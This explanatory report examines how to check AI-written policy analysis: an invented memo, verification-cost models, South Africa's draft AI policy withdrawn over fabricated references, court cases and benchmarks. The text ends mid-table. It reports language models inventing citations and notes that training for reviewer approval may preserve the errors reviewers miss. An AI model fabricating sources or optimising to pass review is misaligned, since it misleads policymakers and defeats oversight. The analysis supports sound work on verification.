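# Checking AI-produced AI governance and policy analysis

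## What does AI-written governance analysis contain, and what does checking it involve?

AI governance consists of the laws, standards and institutions that shape how companies build AI systems and how people use them. Governance analysis is the written work that informs it: evidence reviews, draft provisions, forecasts of a rule's effects, and recommendations. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now write some of this analysis, often much faster than anyone can check that it is right.

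Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026), in *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, distinguish four jobs that a language model can do in policymaking: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting text. They think drafting is perhaps the job current models do best. Governments have started on several of the four. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments so that staff can compare them, and New Zealand's law-drafting office has tested AI first drafts of the notes that explain each clause of a bill, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* In the United States, McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, goes back to 2023, when Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution with text from ChatGPT. The US Department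 of Transportation now plans to draft safety regulations with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel told staff that a draft rule should take no more than 20 minutes and that "we want good enough", according to the ProPublica investigation in Salon's *Trump administration plans to write regulations using AI* (2026). (Congressional lawyers, for their part, say that fixing an AI-drafted bill takes longer than drafting it, as Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write*, reports.)

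Surveys differ on how common AI use is among policy researchers. In APPAM's *2026 AI Survey* (2026), which drew 322 responses from members and non-members of an American association of policy researchers, 84% had used a general AI assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and a third used AI tools daily or almost daily. *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis*, based on eight interviews and a survey sent to 554 analysts at 94 British think tanks, calls the technology's role there "rather insignificant". These findings conflict less than they appear to, because APPAM counted any use in the past year and recruited through newsletters and social media, which probably drew people already interested in AI. Use can also range from asking a chatbot a question to handing over a whole piece of work. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional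 Associations to Help* (2026) cites an Anthropic survey of 1,260 social scientists in which more than 80% had tried chatbots in their research but only 20% had adopted coding agents, programs that independently carry out a long series of steps on a computer.

### A policy pitch in ten minutes

ChinaTalk's *Adventures in Vibecoding Policy* describes what a coding agent can do with a policy idea. (ChinaTalk is a newsletter on China and technology, and "vibecoding" is slang for making software by telling an AI what you want.) A Senate staffer had asked the article's writer for ways to help the American biotech industry against Chinese competition. Biotech was not the writer's field, but he came up with a 10% levy on revenue from Chinese drugs licensed into the US market, which would pay for research in the United States. He typed the idea into Claude Code, an Anthropic tool that follows plain-English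 instructions to write programs, edit files and do research on the internet. He told it to look into the legislative and regulatory routes, build a website pitching the levy, and write some legislative text.

Ten minutes later he had a site he found completely plausible, for about $5 in usage fees. It wasn't good enough for him to publish, but he thought it argued for its policy better than lobbying groups' landing pages do.

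Then he sent the site to friends. Arnab Datta, who works at a think tank, replied that raising drug prices was bad politics. A friend in biotech corporate development pointed out that future deals would factor the levy into their prices, and that European companies, which were not subject to it, would be better placed to license drugs from China. The writer went back to Claude Code for a more nuanced version, and then for a page arguing against the idea. The page's first arguments, that the levy would breach world trade rules and cut off access to breakthrough drugs, did not move him, but later ones did. When he asked whether the idea was any good, the answer was roughly a B+.

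This is one writer's anecdote, and nobody scored the output, so it is good evidence about what it takes to produce the writing but weak evidence about quality. Both objections arrived in a message or two because the writer knew the right people; a reader without those friends would have had to find and pay for the same knowledge. Both concerned economics and politics, and ChinaTalk doesn't report that a lawyer read the legislative text. The article also describes the levy as 10% of profits, while the prompt had 10% of revenue. A drug sold at a loss would incur a levy on revenue but not one on profits, and the website's polished design doesn't help a reader notice the discrepancy.

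### One memo, six kinds of claim

A smaller example makes it easier to see what there is to check. The following memo is invented, and so are the state, the statute and the study in it. An aide to a state legislator asks an AI system whether AI developers should have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and gets six lines back:

1. A fact about an existing law: "State law currently gives AI developers 15 days to report a serious incident."
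2. A finding attributed to a study: "A 2024 study of 60 companies found that shorter reporting deadlines cut repeat incidents by 40%."
3. A draft clause: "A developer shall report a serious incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of discovering it."
4. A forecast of effects: "If the legislature adopts this duty, serious incidents will fall by a fifth within three years."
5. A judgment that the bill can pass: "The bill has a realistic path through both chambers this session."
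6. A recommendation that weighs values: "The legislature should adopt the duty, because earlier warning to the public is worth the burden on developers."

The memo takes a few minutes and a few cents to write. The time, money and expertise needed to check it vary by claim. The aide can check the line about the 15 days by opening the statute, but needs a lawyer to check the clause. No amount of money will settle the forecast this year because of its feedback delay, the time between making a claim and the event or ruling that shows whether it was right.

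Real figures for both producing and checking the same piece of AI analysis are rare, but the British government has published some for its tool Consult. Stokel-Walker reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water sector into themes in about two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. By the government's own account of its tool, checking therefore took about eleven times as long as production. Even so, the check was partial, since 22 hours spread over 50,000 responses is about a second and a half each, and the experts must have looked at samples or at the themes as a whole. Checking time always depends on the particular check chosen, and a quicker one was usually available.

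When the real test is years away or can't happen, people use a proxy check, which is a substitute they can run now. For example, they might ask a lawyer how a court would rule on the clause, or an experienced lobbyist how the vote on the bill would go.

### Why writing gets cheaper and checking does not

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn this asymmetry into an economic model. They give each task two costs. The cost to automate it is

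$$c_A = \frac{H}{K_C\,(A + K_{IP})}$$

where $H$ stands for how complicated the task is (how many subtle variables the right answer depends on), $K_C$ for computing power, $A$ for public knowledge and $K_{IP}$ for private data. Double the computing power and the cost halves. The cost to verify the result is

$$c_H = w(S)\,\frac{t_{fb}}{S}$$

where $t_{fb}$ is the feedback delay, $S$ the experience of the human checker and $w(S)$ the wage that such experience commands. Computing power does not appear in the second formula at all.

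A checker's experience affects the cost of a check in two opposing ways. An experienced checker can often predict how something will turn out without waiting for it, which lowers the cost, but she also charges more. If pay rises faster than experience, a more experienced checker costs more per check. Suppose wages grow with the 1.5th power of experience. A lawyer with four times the experience of a colleague then earns eight times as much and works four times as fast, so each clause she reviews costs twice as much.

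Two thresholds divide all tasks into four zones. AI is cheap at a task when $c_A$ lies below the human wage, and a check is affordable when $c_H$ lies below a budget $B$, the most that anyone will pay for it. Tasks that are cheap to automate and affordable to verify fall in the Safe Industrial Zone. Tasks that are cheap to automate and too expensive to verify fall in the Runaway Risk Zone. The Human Artisan Zone holds work that AI cannot do cheaply but that people can check, and the Pure Tacit Zone holds work where neither is feasible. Catalini and colleagues do not discuss memos, though they do name macroeconomic policy, along with corporate strategy and venture capital, among the fields where checking costs too much. Applied to the six lines, their definitions give roughly this:

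| Line of the memo | What would settle it | Feedback delay | Zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing law | The text of the statute | Minutes | Safe Industrial |
| Study finding | The text of the study, for whether it reports the 40% | Minutes to hours | Safe Industrial |
| Draft clause | A court ruling; a lawyer's review as proxy | Years; weeks for the proxy | Safe Industrial if someone pays the lawyer, otherwise Runaway Risk |
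| Forecast | Incident counts, set against what would have happened without the duty | Three years or more | Runaway Risk |
| Judgment that the bill can pass | A vote, if the bill gets one | Months, or no end | Runaway Risk |
| Recommendation | No event settles how to weigh the values | No end | Runaway Risk as text, Pure Tacit as a decision |

The entry for the clause shows that a zone depends partly on the reader. A ministry with a legal department has a large $B$ and an aide working alone has almost none, so the same sentence can be safe for the ministry and risky for the aide. Catalini and colleagues similarly argue that budgets for checking are high where someone is liable for failure and collapse where the harm is diffuse. Legislators seldom face any consequences for a forecast that turns out to be wrong.

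The lower rows also fit the table less neatly than they appear to. All six lines take almost no effort to generate as text, which would put every one of them on the easy-to-produce side. But the work behind "the bill has a realistic path" consists of asking members how they will vote, and a language model can't do much of that. ChinaTalk's writer makes the same distinction, expecting the value of think-tank staff to shift towards taste and face-to-face persuasion as research gets cheaper. So the real vote count probably belongs in the Human Artisan Zone, while a sentence that merely reads as if someone had counted votes belongs in the Runaway Risk Zone. Catalini and colleagues call long-delay domains "dangerously easy to fake", apparently because persuasive text can pass for the result long before the result comes in.

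This is all theory, and Catalini and colleagues measured no checking costs. Their core model takes wages, checking budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and assumes that cost rises in strict proportion to delay. Taken literally, this means that if the statute takes ten minutes to look up and the forecast takes three years to come due, the same expert's check of the forecast costs about 158,000 times as much, even though someone could read off the incident count in five minutes once the three years were over. They argue that the price covers being answerable for the outcome in the meantime, as well as the time spent inspecting. That makes sense for an investor whose money is at stake, but less sense for a policy analyst. The model's general conclusion that computing power helps little with checks that have to wait for events or scarce experts is more believable than any figure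 derived from it.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard to supervise

Delay is one reason a check may be impossible. Another is that people may not recognize a right answer. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result, has clear criteria of success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task has no such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people are good at judging whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of one. In a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, human judgment about the output is systematically flawed.

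Bowkis and colleagues wrote about AI safety research, where researchers cannot directly measure whether a future system will behave well and have to reason from proxies. Policy analysis has much the same problem, so the terms apply fairly well, though each line of the memo fits them imperfectly.

The line about the 15 days is crisp. Whether this is the statute that matters, and whether another law already covers the same incidents, is less crisp. Bowkis and colleagues warn that crisp-looking tasks tend to contain judgment calls like these. Whether the study reports a 40% drop is crisp, but what the drop implies for AI developers is fuzzy, and drawing conclusions from a research paper is one of their own examples of a fuzzy task. The clause's cross-references are crisp, but whether "serious incident" covers the right events is fuzzy, and lawyers may well disagree about it. To show that the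 clause is hard to supervise, one would need evidence that lawyers' judgments go wrong in a consistent direction, not just that lawyers disagree.

The forecast fits the scheme worst. "Serious incidents will fall by a fifth within three years" could have a crisp criterion, given a fixed definition and an agreed count, but the legislator needs to judge it today, when she can only go by whether it sounds right. A claim's crispness is therefore separate from its feedback delay, and the forecast does well only on crispness. The forecast is also conditional on the duty being adopted, and a fall in incidents after adoption would not show that the duty caused it.

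Even the outcome is ambiguous evidence about whether the bill could pass, because a bill that fails might have passed with better handling. The recommendation raises a more basic problem with the definition. Calling human judgment systematically flawed assumes there is a correct answer it departs from. That assumption is reasonable for the factual part of the recommendation, such as how heavy the burden on developers would be. The other part is how much burden an earlier warning is worth. Two people who agree on every fact may still disagree about that, and it isn't clear that either of them is mistaken.

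### Why a polished text says little about which lines are sound

Bowkis and colleagues give writing as an example of a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. People can tell clear prose from muddled prose, so their ratings work well as a training signal, and models trained on them write well. The same raters cannot tell a sound three-year forecast from an unsound one. A model can therefore become excellent at the part of the memo that people judge reliably while its forecasts stay as they were. (Training for human approval may even leave behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.)

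Fourie and colleagues explain that a language model builds its output piece by piece, each time picking from the continuations it scores as likely. It produces a true sentence about a statute and a made-up one about a study by the same procedure, so both sound equally confident. With a human author, a reader could often guess from a vague passage or a missing page number where the research was thin. Fourie and colleagues advise treating everything a model writes as unverified until someone has checked it against the original sources.

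ChinaTalk's article describes how its writer, before the biotech levy, had Claude Code build a website against a new rule on green cards and then make versions for five political viewpoints, from MAGA to progressive. This was close to an experiment, because changing the audience can't have made the case against the rule sounder or weaker. It changed how persuasive the site would be to a given reader, and readers perceive that persuasiveness as quality. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, notes that language models produce large amounts of convincing text on technical subjects, whereas American judges reviewing a regulation often comb through it for factual and logical errors.

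*The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) presents a second theoretical model, in which human checking effort grows in proportion to the size of the output unless a machine can test whether the output is correct. The paper includes standard reports among the tasks where AI does the writing but a person still has to review the result. It also shows how small error rates add up. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being right, all of them are right only 36.6% of the time. A 100-claim policy report with that error rate would probably contain at least one mistake, and nothing in the text would show where.

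Liang's sum treats the errors as independent, but in a policy memo they usually are not. If the AI system got its forecast of a one-fifth drop by scaling down the 40% from the study, then misreporting the study also invalidates the forecast and most of the case for the recommendation. Bowkis and colleagues worry about the same problem on a larger scale, where ten research papers all seem to support a conclusion but rest on one shared assumption. Because the study and the forecast agree, the aide may well count them as two reasons to support the bill when she has only one.

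## How quickly can facts and citations be checked, and what does that check miss?

The memo's line about a 2024 study of 60 companies can be wrong or misleading in four ways. The study may not exist. It may exist but not report that shorter deadlines cut repeat incidents by 40%. The 40% may come from a faulty calculation. Or the line may be accurate but misleading because the memo leaves out four other studies that found no effect. Looking up a title takes minutes, and reading the source to see whether it supports the claim takes longer. Redoing a calculation can take minutes or days, depending on whether the data are public. Looking for missing evidence can take almost as much work as doing the research again.

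### Does the source exist?

A language model can cite an article that doesn't exist. Such references are hard to detect because they are often correctly formatted, according to referencing guidance from Stellenbosch University (2026). *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of invented references across several models, describes earlier work by Walters and Wilder, which found that fabricated citations often paired real authors' names with fictitious titles. Reading a reference list therefore reveals very little, and a checker has to look up each entry in a database or in the journal issue it names.

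South Africa's government published its draft national AI policy without doing this. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies released the draft on 10 April 2026, after Cabinet approved it, and gave the public until 10 June to comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The 86-page draft proposed several new institutions, including an AI Ethics Board, an AI Safety Institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI.

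The first warning came from a group called Article One, which had already asked the minister, Solly Malatsi, for a longer comment period. The person who wrote to him for the group describes the discovery in GroundUp's *AI policy debacle shows dangers of technology used without public oversight*. After someone mentioned that the reference list contained a fictitious journal, the writer looked more closely and identified six suspect sources. Malatsi received a letter listing them on 24 April.

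The next day News24's *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) made the problem public. Its reporters had checked all 67 references and concluded that at least six were made up, though they could not establish the exact number. One reference cited the "AI Policy Journal", and News24 found no evidence that it exists. Others cited real journals, with volume and page numbers. The managing editor of the South African Journal of Philosophy said the journal had not published the article attributed to it, and no one with the first author's surname had ever written for it.

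The department at first described the problem as "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. On 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft, saying the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had compromised the document's credibility. ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* reports that a notice in the Government Gazette of 12 June made the withdrawal formal.

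### What the missing check would have cost

Assume three minutes per reference, which is enough to search for the title and, if nothing turns up, to open the contents page of the journal issue. All 67 references then take 201 minutes, or about 3.4 hours. Most real references will take less time than that and most fakes will take more. Finding an article ends the search, but finding nothing leaves the checker unsure whether she looked in the right place. (News24 ended up asking journal editors.)

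A sample would have been enough to raise the alarm. If six of the 67 references are fake, the probability that a random sample of 20 contains at least one of them is

$$1-\frac{\binom{61}{20}}{\binom{67}{20}} \approx 0.89$$

where the fraction is the share of all possible samples of 20 that happen to avoid every fake. Six may be too low a count. TechnoMag's *SA Minister Withdraws National AI Policy Draft, AI Actually Wrote It* prints the six sources named in the letter, and one of News24's five examples is not among them, so the two lists together name seven. With seven fakes, the probability rises to 93%.

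| References sampled | Time at 3 minutes each | Chance of finding at least one of six fakes | Chance of finding a single fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 minutes | 38% | 7% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 64% | 15% |
| 20 | 1 hour | 89% | 30% |
| 40 | 2 hours | 99.7% | 60% |
| 67 | 3.4 hours | 100% | 100% |

Sampling is a good way to expose a careless process but a poor way to find a single error, as the last column shows. The table's figures also depend on the checker recognising every fake she looks up.

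In this case, an official could have found fakes without drawing a random sample, just by checking the reference list from the top. The letter gives each fake's position in the list, and the first three are at 5, 9 and 10. The official would have reached the first nonexistent article after about a quarter of an hour and the next two within half an hour.

### Why nobody looked

The department says it started work on the draft in 2024 and took it through many versions. Malatsi told Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, that his office's feedback was "very, very robust" from the first draft on, but that feedback concerned the substance. "We didn't interrogate the bibliography," he said, in a passage that iAfrica's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* quotes, because he assumed that honest officials would not rely on AI without declaring it.

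A reference in a draft used to be decent evidence that somebody had seen the source, because inventing a journal article with a plausible volume number and page range is more trouble for a human drafter than citing a real one. Language models can generate an invented reference as easily as a real one, so a reference in their drafts no longer provides that evidence.

The reviewers also didn't know to look for anything unusual. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that the department had suspended two officials by the time it appeared before a parliamentary committee on 26 May. The officials had acknowledged, after the fact, that ChatGPT played a part in editing the document. People tend to assume that an edit leaves the sources alone, but a check made before the last AI edit doesn't cover anything that edit adds. The department's director-general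 told the committee that the references came from a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. When pressed, she would not confirm that the fake references in the policy had come from that document.

Malatsi holds that relying on AI is unethical only when people don't declare it. This standard is a weak safeguard because it fails when someone has something to hide or forgets to disclose. He seems to accept this, since ITWeb reported that he told MPs the department needed its own verification systems for cases where nobody discloses. An existence check takes 3.4 hours for a national policy, so a department can run one on every draft and has little reason to make it depend on disclosure.

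Incentives probably mattered too, since before publication no reviewer had much to lose from a bad bibliography. The bad bibliography ended up doing a lot of damage, mostly to the country's policy process. The World Bank left South Africa off its 2026 map of economies with a national AI strategy, citing the withdrawal. The department now aims to take a new draft to Cabinet by March 2027, according to iAfrica's *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*. That is eleven months after Malatsi withdrew the old one.

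The policy itself may still be sound despite the fake references. *Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa's AI Policy Moment*, an essay by a participant in the consultations, calls the draft "in many respects, a strong policy" that came out of a rigorous process. This may well be right, since the case for an AI Safety Institute doesn't depend on one article in a philosophy journal. But the department's reassurance about the substance was premature, because the department was still reviewing the reference list and didn't yet know where the fakes had come from. A fake reference also makes it quite likely that nobody opened other sources on the list, and some of those may be real articles that don't support the policy.

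### True claims with invented sources

A similar mistake had reached an American court more than a year earlier. In Kohls v. Ellison, a challenge to Minnesota's law on deepfakes, the state submitted an expert declaration from Professor Hancock that cited two nonexistent articles and gave the wrong authors for a third. Law360's *4 Do's And Don'ts For Trial Lawyers Using Generative AI* (2025) explains that Hancock had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help with a first draft and had typed "[cite]" wherever he meant to add a source later. The model replaced the placeholders with invented citations, and he did not notice. The plaintiffs raised the problem in November 2024, and a law professor, Eugene Volokh, found that another of the cited articles did not exist, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Judge scolds state over AI errors in ‘deepfakes’ lawsuit* (2025). The judge excluded Hancock's testimony.

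Hancock knew and agreed with the three statements that lacked sources, and he had meant to cite his own article for one of them, so the statements may well have been true. An existence check tests whether readers have a source they can use to verify a claim, not whether the claim is true. An expert may not need the citation, but a legislator's aide who knows nothing about the subject has only the citation to go on.

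In both cases outsiders did the checking. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five incidents in which AI-generated text or citations ended up in official or quasi-official documents. The list includes only incidents that somebody caught, so it is weak evidence of how many documents contain fakes that nobody has looked for.

### How often models invent sources, and whether software can catch it

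Walters and Wilder asked two OpenAI models for short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references by hand. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports that, in this study, 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. A study of economics topics found that over 30% of GPT-3.5's citations did not exist, and that reliability fell as prompts became more specialised. That decline is a bad sign for AI governance, where most questions are specialised and the literature is thin. Both models are now old, so these rates are not a reliable guide to current ones.

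Many current systems search before they write. A deep research agent, for example, runs a series of searches, reads the results, looks for gaps and then writes a long report with citations. Reading real pages should make these systems invent less, and early evidence supported this. ReAct, a 2023 method that alternates reasoning with searches, cut hallucination from 14% to 6% on one measure in question-answering tasks. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites that result as a significant reduction but not an elimination. The paper tests whether the links that commercial systems cite are valid, and finds that high-stakes domains are the most vulnerable.

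Software can do much of the work of checking that citations exist. Crossref is a registry of scholarly publications that programs can query, and one team used it to validate 3,451 citations from four models. At that scale, each lookup takes very little time, so the 3.4 hours above applies to someone checking by hand. A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is fake, because policy documents also cite government reports, consultation submissions and web pages that a scholarly registry may not hold. The South African list contained some of these. It makes sense to let software confirm the journal articles it finds and have a person check the rest.

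A chatbot can also check citations. An economic historian who helped News24 examined three of the suspect citations by hand and then gave them to an AI tool, which also could not find them. This result is mildly encouraging, but all three citations were fake, so the test couldn't show how often the tool would wrongly label a real source as fake.

### Does the source say what is claimed?

A support check means opening the source, finding the passage, and comparing it with the claim, including the group studied and any qualification. At 20 minutes each, 67 sources take about 22 hours, nearly seven times as long as looking them up. A news article takes less than 20 minutes, and a 200-page report takes more. A document can also cite one source for several claims, which adds time because each claim needs its own comparison.

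Sampling is less useful for checking whether sources support their claims than for checking whether they exist, because an hour covers three references instead of 20. A sample with no failures is also weak evidence. If seven of 67 sources fail to support their claims, a random sample of 20 will miss all seven about 7% of the time. For a short document, it is probably better to choose sources by importance. The memo's study of 60 companies is worth reading in full because the forecast and much of the recommendation depend on it, while a source for a background remark can be checked later.

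*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* distinguishes citations that don't support a claim from citations to sources that don't exist. Search is a better remedy for nonexistent sources, because a research agent can still misread a real page. The paper cites the DRACO test, which gave deep research agents 100 tasks across ten domains, drawn from real use of Perplexity, an AI search service. The agents did worst on citation quality and factual accuracy, where even the best system scored 65% and 68%, respectively. These are scores against a marking scheme, so they don't mean that a third of the citations were wrong. They do suggest that unsupported citations are still a problem in systems newer than the models that made up a large share of their references.

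Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do something close to the support check themselves. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, they built a set of claims about published policy reports and asked AI systems to judge how faithful each claim was to its source. They used six categories of truthfulness rather than just true and false, to see how the systems handled unsupported assertions, partial inaccuracies, inferences and conflicting opinions. Overall accuracy ranged from 48% to 54%.

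Three claims about the invented study illustrate these distinctions. "Shorter deadlines cut repeat incidents by 40%" matches the source. "Shorter deadlines cut incidents by 40%" is partly inaccurate, because dropping "repeat" turns a finding about companies' second failures into one about all failures. "Shorter deadlines make companies more careful" is an inference that readers might draw from the study, but the study doesn't state it. A policy memo is much more likely to contain the second and third kinds of claim than an outright falsehood, and a hurried reader will probably accept both.

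An accuracy of about half is well above the 17% that guessing evenly among six categories would give. Some of the mistakes may also be harmless in practice. Suppose a system labels 100 claims, gets 50 exactly right, and in 30 of its 50 errors confuses one kind of flaw with another. (The 30 is made up for illustration and isn't a RAND figure.) It would still separate sound claims from flawed ones 80 times out of 100, which would make it a useful first filter. But someone who needs to know what is wrong with a sentence in order to fix it can't rely on labels that are right only 48 to 54% of the time.

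RAND describes the results as preliminary and the systems as "baseline" configurations, and recommends trying newer reasoning models, so stronger systems might well do better. The benchmark compares each claim with a source report. Abdurahaman and colleagues leave claims that span several documents for future work, although an evidence review consists largely of such claims. The team also tried to have AI write the test claims, but it struggled to produce complex ones and needed substantial human help.

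### Can the calculation be re-run?

Numbers in policy documents often come from simple arithmetic on figures printed in the source, so a reader can repeat the calculation. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (2025), published by the British government, is a good example to practise on. In it, Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues timed two versions of the same piece of research, one with AI tools and one without. For the phase in which the researchers analysed their chosen studies, the table gives 34 hours without AI and 15 with it. That is a saving of 19 hours, or 56%, which matches the executive summary. The discussion section, however, gives a saving of 53% for analysing and summarising the literature. That figure matches neither the saving for the analysis phase nor the saving for analysis and synthesis combined, which is 50%.

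This is a small slip in a careful report, and it takes a few minutes to find. Each of the two percentages looks fine alone, which is why calculations are worth re-running even when every source is real and every quotation is accurate.

Some discrepancies arise because people are counting different things. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) reports that "at least 10%" of the references to academic sources were fake. Six fakes out of 67 references is 9%, but not all 67 were academic, and a smaller total makes the law firm's figure plausible. A checker who only redid the division would have wrongly reported an error.

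Checking takes much more work when a result depends on a dataset and a program. Someone has to obtain both, get the program running and find out which choices the analysts made. If the data are confidential, an outsider may be unable to check the result at all. A spreadsheet or script that anyone can run is much quicker to check than a percentage in a paragraph, and an aide who commissions AI work can ask for one along with the answer with almost no extra effort.

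Even a perfect re-run confirms only that the result follows from the inputs. If repeat incidents in the invented study fell from 50 to 30, a 40% drop is correct, but they may have fallen for reasons unrelated to the deadline.

### What did the analysis leave out?

A checker can verify a citation or a sum by starting from what is on the page, but to find missing evidence she has to run her own search and compare the results with the document. The British comparison is the best available illustration of how much work this takes and how hard the results are to interpret.

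The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that works with the British government, ran the comparison between January and March 2024. Two junior researchers with similar experience received the same briefing and separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One used ordinary searches, while the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2, and two AI tools that find research papers, Elicit and Consensus.

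| Phase | Human-only (hours) | AI-assisted (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysis | 34 | 15 |
| Synthesis | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revisions | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The AI-assisted review took 23% less time than the human-only review. It took 36 fewer hours before revisions, but almost nine more hours to revise, because the government officials who read both first drafts judged it the weaker one. Reviewers found that the AI-assisted draft presented its insights in isolation, while the human-only draft showed how the studies' conclusions related to each other.

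The human-only review included 20 studies and the AI-assisted review included 22, but only four appeared in both, so each review left out most of the studies in the other. Egan and colleagues considered both reference lists credible and could not say which was better.

They also could not say how much of the difference was due to AI. Each review had only one researcher, so the effect of the tools can't be separated from that of personal judgment, and two people working separately without AI might have differed nearly as much. A third review, also done without AI, would have shown how much disagreement to expect between people. The tools clearly accounted for some of the difference, since the first pages of Google Scholar and Elicit results for the same query had no papers in common.

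A method that ecologists use to count fish gives a feel for the size of the gap. They catch and mark some fish, release them, catch a second batch and see how many carry marks. If the two reviews were independent random catches from one pool of suitable studies, its estimated size would be

$$\frac{20 \times 22}{4} = 110$$

and each review would have found about a fifth of it. The assumptions don't really hold. Well-known papers are easier for everyone to find, which makes the estimate too low, while different search tools fish in different parts of the pond, which makes it too high. Both researchers were also picking a shortlist and not trying to catch everything. Still, the figure suggests that a credible list of 20 studies on a broad question can leave out most of the relevant literature.

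The different evidence in the two reviews led to partly different conclusions. Each review identified six mechanisms, and Egan and colleagues count four of them as thematically similar, but some of the matches are loose. Under the shared theme of cost barriers, the human-only review found that larger firms are better able to absorb the high cost of new technology, while the AI-assisted review found that new technology can lower fixed costs and barriers to entry, particularly for smaller firms. A minister deciding whether small firms need subsidies would get quite different advice from the two reviews.

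The experiment also showed how a review could omit a study without anyone noticing. While screening papers against the inclusion criteria, Claude wrongly stated that one study did not cover the UK. The information was in a footnote, and the researcher caught the mistake by opening the paper. Otherwise the study would have been dropped, and checking the finished review would not have revealed that it had been a candidate.

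All these tools date from early 2024. Newer ones search more widely and read longer documents, so the hours and error rates are mostly out of date. The disagreement about what is relevant may last longer, because search is only one of its causes.

A more recent test takes search out of the picture. Cole, Deschryvere and colleagues (2026), in *From Policy Documents to Structured Survey Responses*, used a database of science and innovation policies that the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, maintain together. National experts fill it in by linking to web pages about each policy and answering a survey. The team gave GPT-4o the same pages for 845 policies in six countries and had it answer the survey too, for about €447, or 53 cents a policy. (The paper is new, but the model dates from 2024.)

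The model and the experts agreed 84 to 95% of the time on structured questions, such as which groups a policy targets. This measure is generous because it counts a policy as a match if the model and the expert share at least one label. Out of 33 possible target groups, the experts ticked between four and five per policy and the model between five and six. If one person ticked five groups at random and another ticked six, they would share at least one about two-thirds of the time. Compared with that baseline, 95% is good but less remarkable, and it doesn't show how many of the expert's labels the model missed.

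Although the model and the experts read the same pages, their answers to the free-text question about a policy's objectives had no overlap in about 36% of cases. The model tended to describe procedures and implementation steps, while the experts described what the policy was for, so the model often left out what the expert considered the main point. GPT-4o also judged the overlap, and a judge built on the same model that wrote the answers may miss the same things.

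For many policies, there was little to read. The share with no web link, or with a link to fewer than about 100 words of text, ranged from 25% in Germany to 47% in Türkiye. Officials' knowledge of those policies is in their heads or in unpublished files, so searching the web won't show a model, or the person checking it, that something is missing.

A full omission check therefore means repeating the search. In the British comparison, the human researcher spent 33 hours on scanning and selection for a list of 20 studies, more than the 22 hours estimated for support checks on South Africa's 67 references. Few people will spend that long checking a memo. One of the follow-up studies that Egan and colleagues propose suggests a quicker proxy, which is to agree on the definitive sources for a topic beforehand and see whether a review finds them. The aide could ask one supporter and one opponent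 of the reporting duty to name five sources each before she shows them the memo, then check whether it includes them. This takes two emails if she knows the right people. It will reveal if the memo omits a landmark study or a side of the debate, but not if it omits evidence that neither person has heard of.

Governments already use a larger version of this proxy when they publish a draft and let interested parties object to what it ignores. In April, for example, Article One told Malatsi that his draft gave too little background on the impact of AI. He withdrew the draft two days after the letter about the fake sources, with more than six weeks left in the comment period.

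## How long does legal review of an AI-drafted provision take?

A careful lawyer might need two or three days to review the memo's one-sentence clause, and a court ruling on it could come a year or more after it takes effect. The aide can't speed up the review by looking up sources, because a draft clause doesn't cite any. The reviewer has to work out what the clause would make people do, which depends on other laws that the clause may not mention.

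To turn the memo's sentence into a bill, the AI system has to fit it into existing law. Suppose the state has an AI Incidents Act, also invented, and the system drafts this:

> In section 12 of the AI Incidents Act, replace subsection (a) with: "(a) A developer shall report a serious incident to the Attorney General within 72 hours of discovering it."

The bill leaves two other parts of the Act alone:

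> Section 2(f): "Serious incident" means an event that a developer has determined, after investigation, to have caused a death, a serious injury or property damage above $1 million.
>
> Section 30: A developer that violates section 12 owes a civil penalty of up to $100,000.

The draft has a serious flaw that a proofreader would probably miss. The table shows the steps of a full review. The hours are illustrative assumptions for a lawyer who already knows the field.

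| Step | Lawyer's time | What software can do | What settles a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-references and defined terms | 30 minutes | Nearly all of it | The text of the Act |
| Fit with existing statutes | 4 hours | Find laws that may conflict | A specialist's reading, or a court if someone sues |
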